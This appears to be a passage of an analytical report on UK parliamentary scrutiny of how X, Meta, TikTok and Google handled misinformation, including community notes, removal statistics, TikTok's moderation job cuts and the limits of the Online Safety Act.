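In autumn 2025 a fake video showed Freeman leaving the Conservatives for Reform UK. He said it had appeared on YouTube and Facebook, then on X, and had caused real confusion in his constituency. Nobody suggested the video was illegal. Freeman asked each company what it would do about it.

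Darmé gave no clear answer about the fake video. She said Google Search would put articles debunking it near the top of the results but would not necessarily remove it, since people might want to look it up. YouTube might treat it as misrepresentation, she said, but she would have to see it first. Freeman said the video was still online.

Law was fairly confident that the video broke TikTok's rule on harmful misinformation, and said TikTok would have taken it down. TikTok also bans deepfakes of public figures endorsing a political view. But its staff had searched for the video and found no copies, so TikTok hadn't had to decide whether to remove it.

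X's elections policy applies only before an election, for up to about 90 days. At other times, Fernández said, X considers whether someone has significantly altered the media, whether they shared it deceptively, and whether it "causes widespread confusion", which X judges from the conversation on its platform. Freeman objected that a video could confuse his whole constituency but get little notice nationally. Fernández didn't know whether X had acted.

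X's written rule is broader than the one Fernández described to MPs. In his April letter, he wrote that X prohibits manipulated media that "may result in widespread confusion on public issues", affect public safety or cause serious harm. Under that wording, X could act before confusion spread, whereas the rule he described to MPs would require it to wait until people were confused and much of the damage was done.

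Meta had labelled the video and ranked it lower, but not removed it. Rebecca Stimson said Meta would take a harder line on something such as a false election date. Her main reason for labelling was that Meta could never find every copy, so it was better for constituents who came across one to see the correction. Onwurah asked why Meta could find every copy of a Beatles song but not of this video. Stimson said people edit the videos, and Onwurah said she didn't believe her.

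Stimson's reason isn't really an argument for labelling over removal, because Meta can't label the copies it can't find either. A better argument would have been that somebody who sees a labelled copy on Facebook will recognise an unlabelled one elsewhere. That depends on people noticing labels. Stimson told MPs that something like 95% of people do not forward a post labelled as false, but in its letter the following month, Meta (2026) said that 95% do not click through a fact-checker's warning screen to view the post. A screen that covers a video is much stronger than a label beside it, and choosing not to watch is different from choosing not to share.

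### Community notes and fact-checkers

X's main answer to misleading posts is community notes. Volunteers need an account in good standing and a verified phone number, and X picks at random from those who qualify. New contributors start by rating other people's notes on whether they use neutral language, cite a good source and address the post's claim. Those who do this well earn the right to write notes, which they can later lose.

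X's software compares the people who rated a proposed note and shows it only once contributors who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. A post's author has no veto, although Darlington worried that Tate would have to approve a note on his own post. A better-rated note can replace the first, and one that stays up for two weeks becomes permanent. Since the 2025 hearing, X has also let contributors use AI to draft notes, which human contributors then rate.

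Fernández said that, according to independent academic research, posts with notes were 80% more likely to be deleted and 50% to 61% less likely to be shared. Even if those figures are right, they only describe posts that have received a note. A note cannot undo earlier sharing, and agreement between opponents may well take longest on the subjects that divide them most.

Southport was a case of this kind. Onwurah said there had been no notes on the posts that misnamed the killer, and Darlington said there were none on the two hotel posts. Fernández maintained that notes did correct the false name, but he accepted that it had been "an early challenge" and that X had a problem with speed and scale. Both accounts could be true if the notes reached some posts late and others not at all. Notes are also no use against threats, because adding context to a call to shoot the prime minister doesn't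 make it less threatening.

According to Fernández's letter, 705,555 posts received a note in 2025, up from 574,303 in 2024. At about 500 million posts a day, the 2025 figure is roughly one post in 260,000, though most posts need no correction. Van Mierlo pointed out that a rise in notes might simply mean a rise in misinformation. The letter also corrected Fernández's statement to MPs in March that X had over 76,000 contributors in the UK. That was the figure for 2024, and by 2025 it had fallen to just over 71,000.

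Meta is also trying community notes in the United States, where Stimson said about 180,000 contributors had written some 2 million notes. Stimson corrected Kit Malthouse, who thought Meta had scrapped professional fact-checking altogether. Meta confirmed in April 2026 that it still used outside fact-checkers in the UK. Stimson said Meta had no immediate plan to replace them with notes, although it hoped eventually to introduce notes worldwide. TikTok uses the news agency Reuters to check claims in the UK.

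### What a removal rate leaves out

Law told MPs in 2025 that TikTok's proactive removal rate was 98.2%, and in 2026 that it was 99.3%. This is the share of removed content that TikTok found before any user reported it.

Suppose that 1,000 posts break the rules. The company finds 490, users report another 10, and nobody finds the remaining 500. The company found 490 of the 500 posts it removed itself, so its rate is 98%, even though half the posts that break the rules are still up. If users hadn't reported any, the rate would have been 100%, with 510 posts still up.

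TikTok's figures mean that of every 1,000 videos it removed, it found 982 itself in 2025 and 993 in 2026. They do not measure how many it missed. Law said that TikTok had "removed 99.3% of violative content on a proactive basis", which could easily be misread as 99.3% of all the videos on TikTok that broke its rules.

Later he said that 0.7% of TikTok's content broke its rules, and concluded that the other 99.3% did not. This figure matches the earlier 99.3% by coincidence, as the two measure different things. It has the same weakness if, as seems likely, the 0.7% counts only the rule-breaking videos that TikTok caught.

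The rate does have some value. Law said it had been between 80% and 90% a few years earlier, and the rise suggests that TikTok relies less on its users to report videos. He also said that 90% of the videos TikTok removed had no views, up from 85%. But MPs cited material that TikTok had missed. Van Mierlo said he had found many videos that morning explaining how to use Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to create nude images of girls. Darlington said there were 73 fake BBC accounts on TikTok.

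A better measure is prevalence, Meta's term for the share of what people see that breaks its rules. Yiu said in 2025 that about five in every 10,000 posts that people might see on Facebook or Instagram contained terrorist material. Prevalence can reveal what moderators missed, provided that someone checks a fair sample of posts.

### More misinformation or less?

In March 2026, Onwurah asked all four companies whether there was more or less misinformation on their services than a year earlier. Fernández of X and Stimson of Meta both said it depended on the definition, and Fernández added that X had more notes. "However you define it," Onwurah told Stimson, who replied that Meta was getting better at finding the most dangerous kinds. Law of TikTok said he would have to check. Darmé of Google said the company's AI products were more accurate than before. Onwurah asked for figures in writing.

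TikTok (2026) came closest to answering. Its letter of 10 April compared the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024.

| TikTok, worldwide | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
| Violative videos as a share of those published | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Misinformation videos removed | About 1.3 million | About 2.8 million |
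| Removed before any user report | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone watched | 80.1% | 93% |

TikTok's removals for misinformation more than doubled. Its percentages imply that the number of published videos also grew, by at least a third, but not enough to explain the increase. There may have been more misinformation, or TikTok may have become better at catching it. TikTok warned that new tools, elections and wars can affect the numbers. The figures are also global, whereas Onwurah had asked what British people were seeing.

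Meta replied that it was "not possible to provide prevalence figures for misinformation". It can list the kinds of violent image it bans, but it cannot list every falsehood, what is true can change from one minute to the next, and people exaggerate and joke. These are good reasons not to remove every false statement. But Meta does remove misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, so it must be able to recognise both kinds, and it could estimate how common they are by checking a sample of posts each year.

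When the committee asked again in May, Meta (2026) repeated that it could not give a figure. It instead reported that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, down from 1.4 billion a year earlier, and had broken up six covert influence networks in the first half of 2026. But many of the people who passed on the false name after Southport presumably used their real accounts.

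In its letter, X listed its rules, its notes and the accounts it had suspended, but did not say whether misinformation had gone up or down. Suspensions for spam and manipulation appear to have fallen from 465.9 million to 282.6 million, but X renamed the category between the two years, so the figures may not cover the same behaviour.

Google answered a different question, giving test scores for Gemini 3, the AI model that writes the AI Overviews summaries above its search results. The model scored 72.1% on a test of factual accuracy, and Google added two scores from tests of advanced reasoning. It gave no score from the previous year for comparison and no figure for misinformation on YouTube. Difficult test questions are also a poor guide to what people in Britain search for.

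Google has a particular responsibility for AI Overviews because it writes them itself. In 2025 Darlington told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Overviews had given false and racist figures for the average IQ of people in Pakistan, Kenya and Sierra Leone. Amanda Storey said this broke Google's policies and accepted Onwurah's complaint that the problem had taken longer than a matter of days to fix. Google now aims not to show an Overview when there is too little reliable material on a subject.

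### Were TikTok's job cuts still "proposals"?

In February 2025 Law reassured MPs that TikTok employed tens of thousands of trust and safety professionals. That August TikTok announced cuts to those teams, putting more than 400 London jobs at risk, and said it would use AI more. Onwurah wrote that this appeared to contradict "the clear commitments that TikTok made only recently to us", DIGIT reported.

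Law replied on 7 November that "the cuts remain proposals only". Sky News then reported that more than 400 workers had agreed to leave and only five were still in consultation. TikTok had told staff to sign by 31 October if they wanted the better terms. Those who signed had handed in their laptops and lost access to TikTok's systems. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers' Union called the cuts "a plan that's been executed".

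When the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner asked about this in 2026, Law said the cuts had not happened when he wrote. He then acknowledged that some people had already signed settlements, but said others were still in consultation and UK employment law required TikTok to complete the process. Zeichner said this felt "a bit semantic".

Law may have been right about employment law, but his letter gave MPs the wrong impression. The phrase "proposals only" suggested that TikTok might still change its mind. If Sky's figures are right, nearly everyone affected had already agreed to go, and Law could easily have said so while explaining that the consultation was still open.

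MPs also asked whether the cuts would make TikTok less safe. Onwurah said in November that the company had "come up empty" when asked to show that the cuts would not do so, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). Law said in 2026 that TikTok had tested the changes first and had shared some of the results with Ofcom. He added that some of the lost jobs had involved labelling material to train AI, and that human moderators had to see 76% less graphic content because of automation.

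TikTok's April figures show faster removals in the quarter when these workers left. But the former moderators told Sky News they worried about AI's ability to tell an ironic comment from a real threat, and the removal figures don't include threats that the software misclassifies as jokes.

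## Legal responsibility: the Online Safety Act and the changes the committee sought

A company can fail to enforce its own rules without breaking the law. In March 2026 George Freeman asked whether TikTok would face any sanction for allowing material that its policies forbid. Ali Law told Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Online Safety Act covers only "some aspects of harm". The committee had spent much of the previous year asking the government to deal with what the Act leaves out.

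### What the Act covers

The Act became law in October 2023, six years after the government's first consultation paper. Online services must assess the risk that people will use them to spread illegal content, and act against that content. They must also protect children from some legal material, such as pornography and content about eating disorders. Ofcom writes codes of practice that explain how to meet these duties, and it can demand information and impose fines.

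Ofcom judges a company's systems more than individual posts. On 29 April 2025 Emily Darlington asked Mark Bunting, who worked on Ofcom's online safety strategy, whether Ofcom had the power to stop online grooming and the radicalisation of boys. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it could make sure companies had good systems for finding and acting on such risks. Kit Malthouse asked whether "good" meant that 50% got through, or 20%. Bunting replied that the Act did not require Ofcom to assess that, only whether the processes were robust. This is a sensible way to regulate a service with millions of new posts a day, but a company can comply while a lot of harmful material stays up.

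The Act mostly does not cover legal misinformation, because the previous government dropped the bill's provisions on legal material that might harm adults. A false post can still fall under the Act for another reason, such as stirring up racial hatred, harassing somebody, harming children in one of the listed ways or forming part of a foreign state's interference. The foreign interference offence has a high threshold, which makes it difficult to enforce, as Ofcom acknowledged in letters summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with Ofcom relating to disinformation* (2026).

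The Act also made it an offence to send information known to be false with the intention of causing harm. Onwurah told Bunting that somebody had been charged with this over Southport and found not guilty. According to her committee's later report, however, police arrested an X user but did not charge them because there was too little evidence. Intent is hard to prove, especially for a company that knows nothing about the person posting. Steve Race, a Labour MP, said some companies had told the committee they did not understand what Ofcom wanted them to do about this offence. Bunting said Ofcom needed to see more court cases before it could be very directive.

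Some posts about Southport were illegal, such as a call to attack a hotel. Posts that gave the wrong name for the killer were generally legal. So were posts that called him an asylum seeker, because immigration status is not a protected characteristic.

### Would the Act have changed the summer of 2024?

In February 2025 Liz Jarvis, a Liberal Democrat MP, put this question to Meta, TikTok and X. Chris Yiu told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Act was about having good systems and following them, which Meta had tried to do. Law said TikTok was confident in the steps it had taken, and pointed out that Ofcom already regulated it under older rules for video-sharing services. Wifredo Fernández said the Act's approach was consistent with X's own, then quoted its duty to protect free expression.

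None of the companies named anything they would have done differently under the Act, but none said outright that it would have made no difference. In April, Onwurah told Ofcom they had said it "would have done nothing to change their response". Her committee wrote more accurately in its report that the companies were unable to say if or how the Act would have changed their response.

Google's Amanda Storey was more positive. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the codes on illegal content would "probably" have made a difference to online safety overall, though she did not think Google had been much involved. She also warned that when one service tightens up, harm tends to move to another.

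Meta's existing systems may not have been enough. Yiu said that Meta activates its crisis protocols "immediately" in situations like the riots. But according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report, Meta designated the riots under its crisis protocol on 5 August, a week after the attack. Meta's oversight board later found that the company had wrongly left up three posts reported for hate speech and incitement to violence. A regulator with the power to ask about the delay might well have made Meta act faster.

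This was roughly Bunting's argument in April. He said the companies would have had to answer questions about whether they had assessed the risks properly and had a working plan for a crisis. He also said much of the material was illegal anyway, including threats and calls for violent protest. But when Onwurah asked whether the Act dealt with the false claim that the killer was a Muslim immigrant, Bunting agreed it did not, apart from the offence of knowingly sending false information.

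Baroness Jones, then the online safety minister, appeared straight after him and said the Act would have made a "material difference". When Race asked how, she said Ofcom could have insisted that companies take down illegal posts. He asked whether the asylum-seeker claim would have counted as illegal, and she said there were lessons to learn and that Ofcom had to be confident something was illegal before it could intervene. Later she said the codes on illegal content and on children covered misinformation and disinformation.

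Her official, Talitha Rowland, explained this better, saying that misinformation "is not one thing" and that some of it is illegal or harmful to children. Much of it also breaks the larger companies' own rules, which the Act will require them to enforce consistently. That duty could matter a good deal, since TikTok bans harmful misinformation. But a company can avoid the duty by loosening its rules, as Meta had just done.

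Bunting and Jones therefore disagreed less than it seemed, though Bunting's answer made it clearer what would happen if someone invented another killer's name. The committee said it had met "confusion and contradiction at high levels". Its conclusion that the Act would have made little difference to the spread of misleading content in 2024 is well supported. In the report's summary, the committee goes further and says there was little evidence that the parts not yet in force would have made any difference, which gives too little weight to the threats and incitement.

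### Were the statements Meta allowed legal?

After Yiu declined to disown the statements in Meta's leaked guidance, Onwurah said the committee would like to ask Ofcom whether those statements would comply with its future guidelines. Nobody asked Bunting about them when he appeared in April. He said only that Ofcom wants any policy changes companies make to comply with its rules.

Darlington read the statements to Jones instead and asked whether Meta's new rules conflicted with the Act. Jones said that the Act overrides any company's terms of service, and agreed that Ofcom should be reviewing those terms. Paul Waugh then asked whether the government should set minimum terms for every company. Jones replied that the Act focuses on illegal content and on children, and does not cover content that is legal but harmful.

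Neither she nor Bunting told the MPs whether any of the statements was illegal. That would have been hard to judge without context, because a slur that is lawful in one post might be part of a crime in another that urges people to attack a mosque. But Ofcom could reasonably explain how a company should tell the two apart, and Onwurah's question was fair.

### What the committee asked for

The committee published its report on 11 July 2025. It was somewhat reassured that the companies accepted they were accountable to Parliament, but not by their explanations of how their services work. It had asked several of them for a high-level representation of their recommendation algorithms, but did not think they had provided enough. Meta sent some written detail, TikTok sent an infographic, and X had published part of its code two years earlier.

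The committee wanted the government to commission independent research into how far the companies' algorithms spread harmful content. The researchers would have full access to the data and to the goals the companies set for the algorithms. Jones had already agreed that policy in this area lacked an evidence base. If the research found significant harm, companies would have to publish what they would do about it. Ofcom could fine those that failed to comply £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For Meta, that would be up to $16.4 billion, based on the revenue figure Onwurah gave.

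Independently of the research, the committee wanted a law requiring companies to demote misleading content that could cause significant harm, if fact-checkers had identified it or it cited unreliable sources. It also wanted a prominent button that would let users delete everything a recommendation algorithm had stored about them. Meta and TikTok already offered a reset, but the committee noted that such controls can be hard to find.

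In a crisis, companies would follow a protocol drawn up by Ofcom. It would cover search engines, messaging services, AI services and small but risky sites as well as the big social networks. The European Union's Digital Services Act already has a crisis procedure that can require companies to adapt their algorithms and advertising.

The committee was less decisive about whether social media companies are publishers. It called them "curators of content" but recognised that treating them as publishers in law would have major consequences, so it asked the government to state its position. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat member, told the companies in March 2026 that choosing what to show people made them publishers.

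The committee asked for visible labels on all AI-generated content, and for generative AI systems to be open to inspection by researchers and public authorities. Jones had said the Act already covers AI because it is technology-neutral. It does cover a fake AI picture posted on Facebook, just as it covers any other post. But Bunting said that chatting with a chatbot is probably not covered in itself. Rowland listed exceptions that are covered, including chatbots that search the web or produce pornography. A chatbot that privately gives someone a false name for a killer could therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to a search engine.

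The largest gap was in advertising. Storey had told MPs that Ofcom was considering a code on the digital advertising market. Bunting said that, apart from the part advertising plays in making companies chase engagement, Ofcom's role was essentially limited to fraudulent adverts. Nobody was responsible for the process that let a site such as Channel3Now earn money from a false story. The committee wanted a regulator with clear standards and penalties for the whole process. Jones referred MPs to another department's taskforce, but Onwurah said she understood it had made little progress.

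Onwurah presented the report to the Commons on 17 July. Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025) records her saying that she spoke for the committee but also for the "hundreds of thousands of people" whose lives the riots had affected. In reply to Jon Pearce, a Labour member of the committee, she said that companies must be held accountable for what they do about false content, whether they use fact-checkers or community notes. She also described Meta's move to notes as happening outside the UK and the US, according to the same record. She seems to have misspoken, since Meta was trying them in the US.

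In May 2026 the government was still resisting MPs' renewed calls for reform, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). Jones had said a year earlier that the priority was to put the existing Act into effect, and that if harm continued the government would take further steps, starting with children. Although there is a case for seeing how a law works before rewriting it, waiting will not show whether the Act can handle misinformation that is legal, because Ofcom has already said that the Act does not cover it.

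### The free-expression objection

The best argument against wider duties comes from the advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation that the Act required Ofcom to set up. Ofcom announced the members about four months late, the day before Bunting's appearance, and called it the Online Information Advisory Committee. Bunting said the new name changed nothing and was easier than saying "mis- and disinformation" every time.

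In its first statutory report, the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026) translated "disinformation and misinformation" as "deceptions and mistakes". It said that asking what Ofcom is doing about online misinformation is much like asking what the regulator is doing about people making mistakes on the internet, and that no society could eliminate them and remain open. The committee thought overreacting might be a greater threat than the falsehoods, and preferred to protect people from specific harms such as fraud and foreign interference.

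Onwurah's committee had anticipated some of this. It said that neither governments nor companies should be "arbiters of truth", and that any restriction should be proportionate and serve a purpose such as public safety or preventing disorder. It mostly proposed demoting posts, which people can still find if they look for them. The companies already demote posts when they choose to, as Meta did with the fake video of Freeman.

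Demotion is still a serious restriction if it cuts engagement as sharply as Meta said it could. A company facing a fine of a tenth of its revenue for showing too much false content, but no penalty for demoting true content, would tend to demote too much. The proposal to demote posts that cite "unreliable sources" is especially risky because somebody would have to keep a list of those sources, and unreliable sources are sometimes right.

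The false name is a much easier case. Police said on 30 July 2024 that it was wrong, and the unrest continued into August. After the police statement, a company could have stopped recommending posts containing the name without deciding any question of politics or religion. The advisory committee's objection does not seem to rule out a narrow duty of this kind, triggered by a specific correction during an emergency.

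But it would not have helped on the first day, before the police had corrected the name. Even afterwards, the law limited what they could say about a 17-year-old suspect. The Home Affairs Committee, another group of MPs, concluded that the lack of information had allowed misinformation to grow. Ravishaan Muthiah, of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, also warned MPs against blaming social media alone. If pigeons had carried the messages, he asked, "would we blame the pigeons?" He was right that the hatred did not begin on X, but X's algorithm promotes posts according to how many people will stop to read them.

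### What had changed by December 2026

Onwurah ended the March 2026 hearing by accusing the companies of complacency. She told them that everything they said they were doing about online harms "is not working", and that if they could not make their products safe, "we need further legislation to make it safe". Freeman had already suggested a simple law under which a person's identity belongs to them and nobody else may use it. Onwurah pressed ministers for action again in a letter on 29 April, and in July she wrote about the stalled advertising taskforce.

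The committee got something close to its crisis protocol. On 1 July a minister told the Commons that newly published codes would require risky platforms to have "a clear crisis playbook" and a direct line to law enforcement, as Westminster Brief records. The government had asked Ofcom to speed up the codes. They should make it harder for a company to take a week to recognise an emergency. But a code can only explain how to meet duties already in the Act, so it cannot require a company to demote false content that is legal. Ofcom also published recommendations on media literacy, including how companies design their services, but these are not enforceable, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Kate Davies, Group Director, Strategy and Research, Ofcom* (2026).

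Public pressure sometimes brought change faster than the law did. Fernández told MPs in March that X had stopped Grok worldwide from creating sexualised images of real people. Darlington credited pressure from the prime minister. Ofcom also investigated Grok.

In October, Ofcom asked for stronger powers to enforce the duties it already has. It can now ask a court to block a service or cut off its income only while the service is still breaking the rules. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, suggested changing this in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. He proposed allowing such orders solely because a company has refused to pay a fine, and letting Ofcom order urgent action without waiting for a court. Neither change would bring misinformation that is legal within the Act.

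Onwurah had asked Bunting in 2025 how Ofcom could cope with companies so much richer than itself. Bunting was confident it had the resources it needed. On 20 October 2026, as chair of the renamed Science and Technology Committee, Onwurah was a guest when the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee questioned Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire. He said Ofcom was asking for more resources, particularly to enforce the government's proposed ban on social media for under-16s. Meta had sued Ofcom three times, he said, and that week two of Ofcom's lawyers were in court against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He said Ofcom might ask the government for more powers where it reached the limits of the Act.

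New duties may not achieve much quickly. Nine months after the duties to protect children took effect, Ofcom found no significant change in how much harmful content children were seeing. The chair quoted this finding in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Those duties cover material that the Act describes in some detail, but misinformation would be much harder to define.
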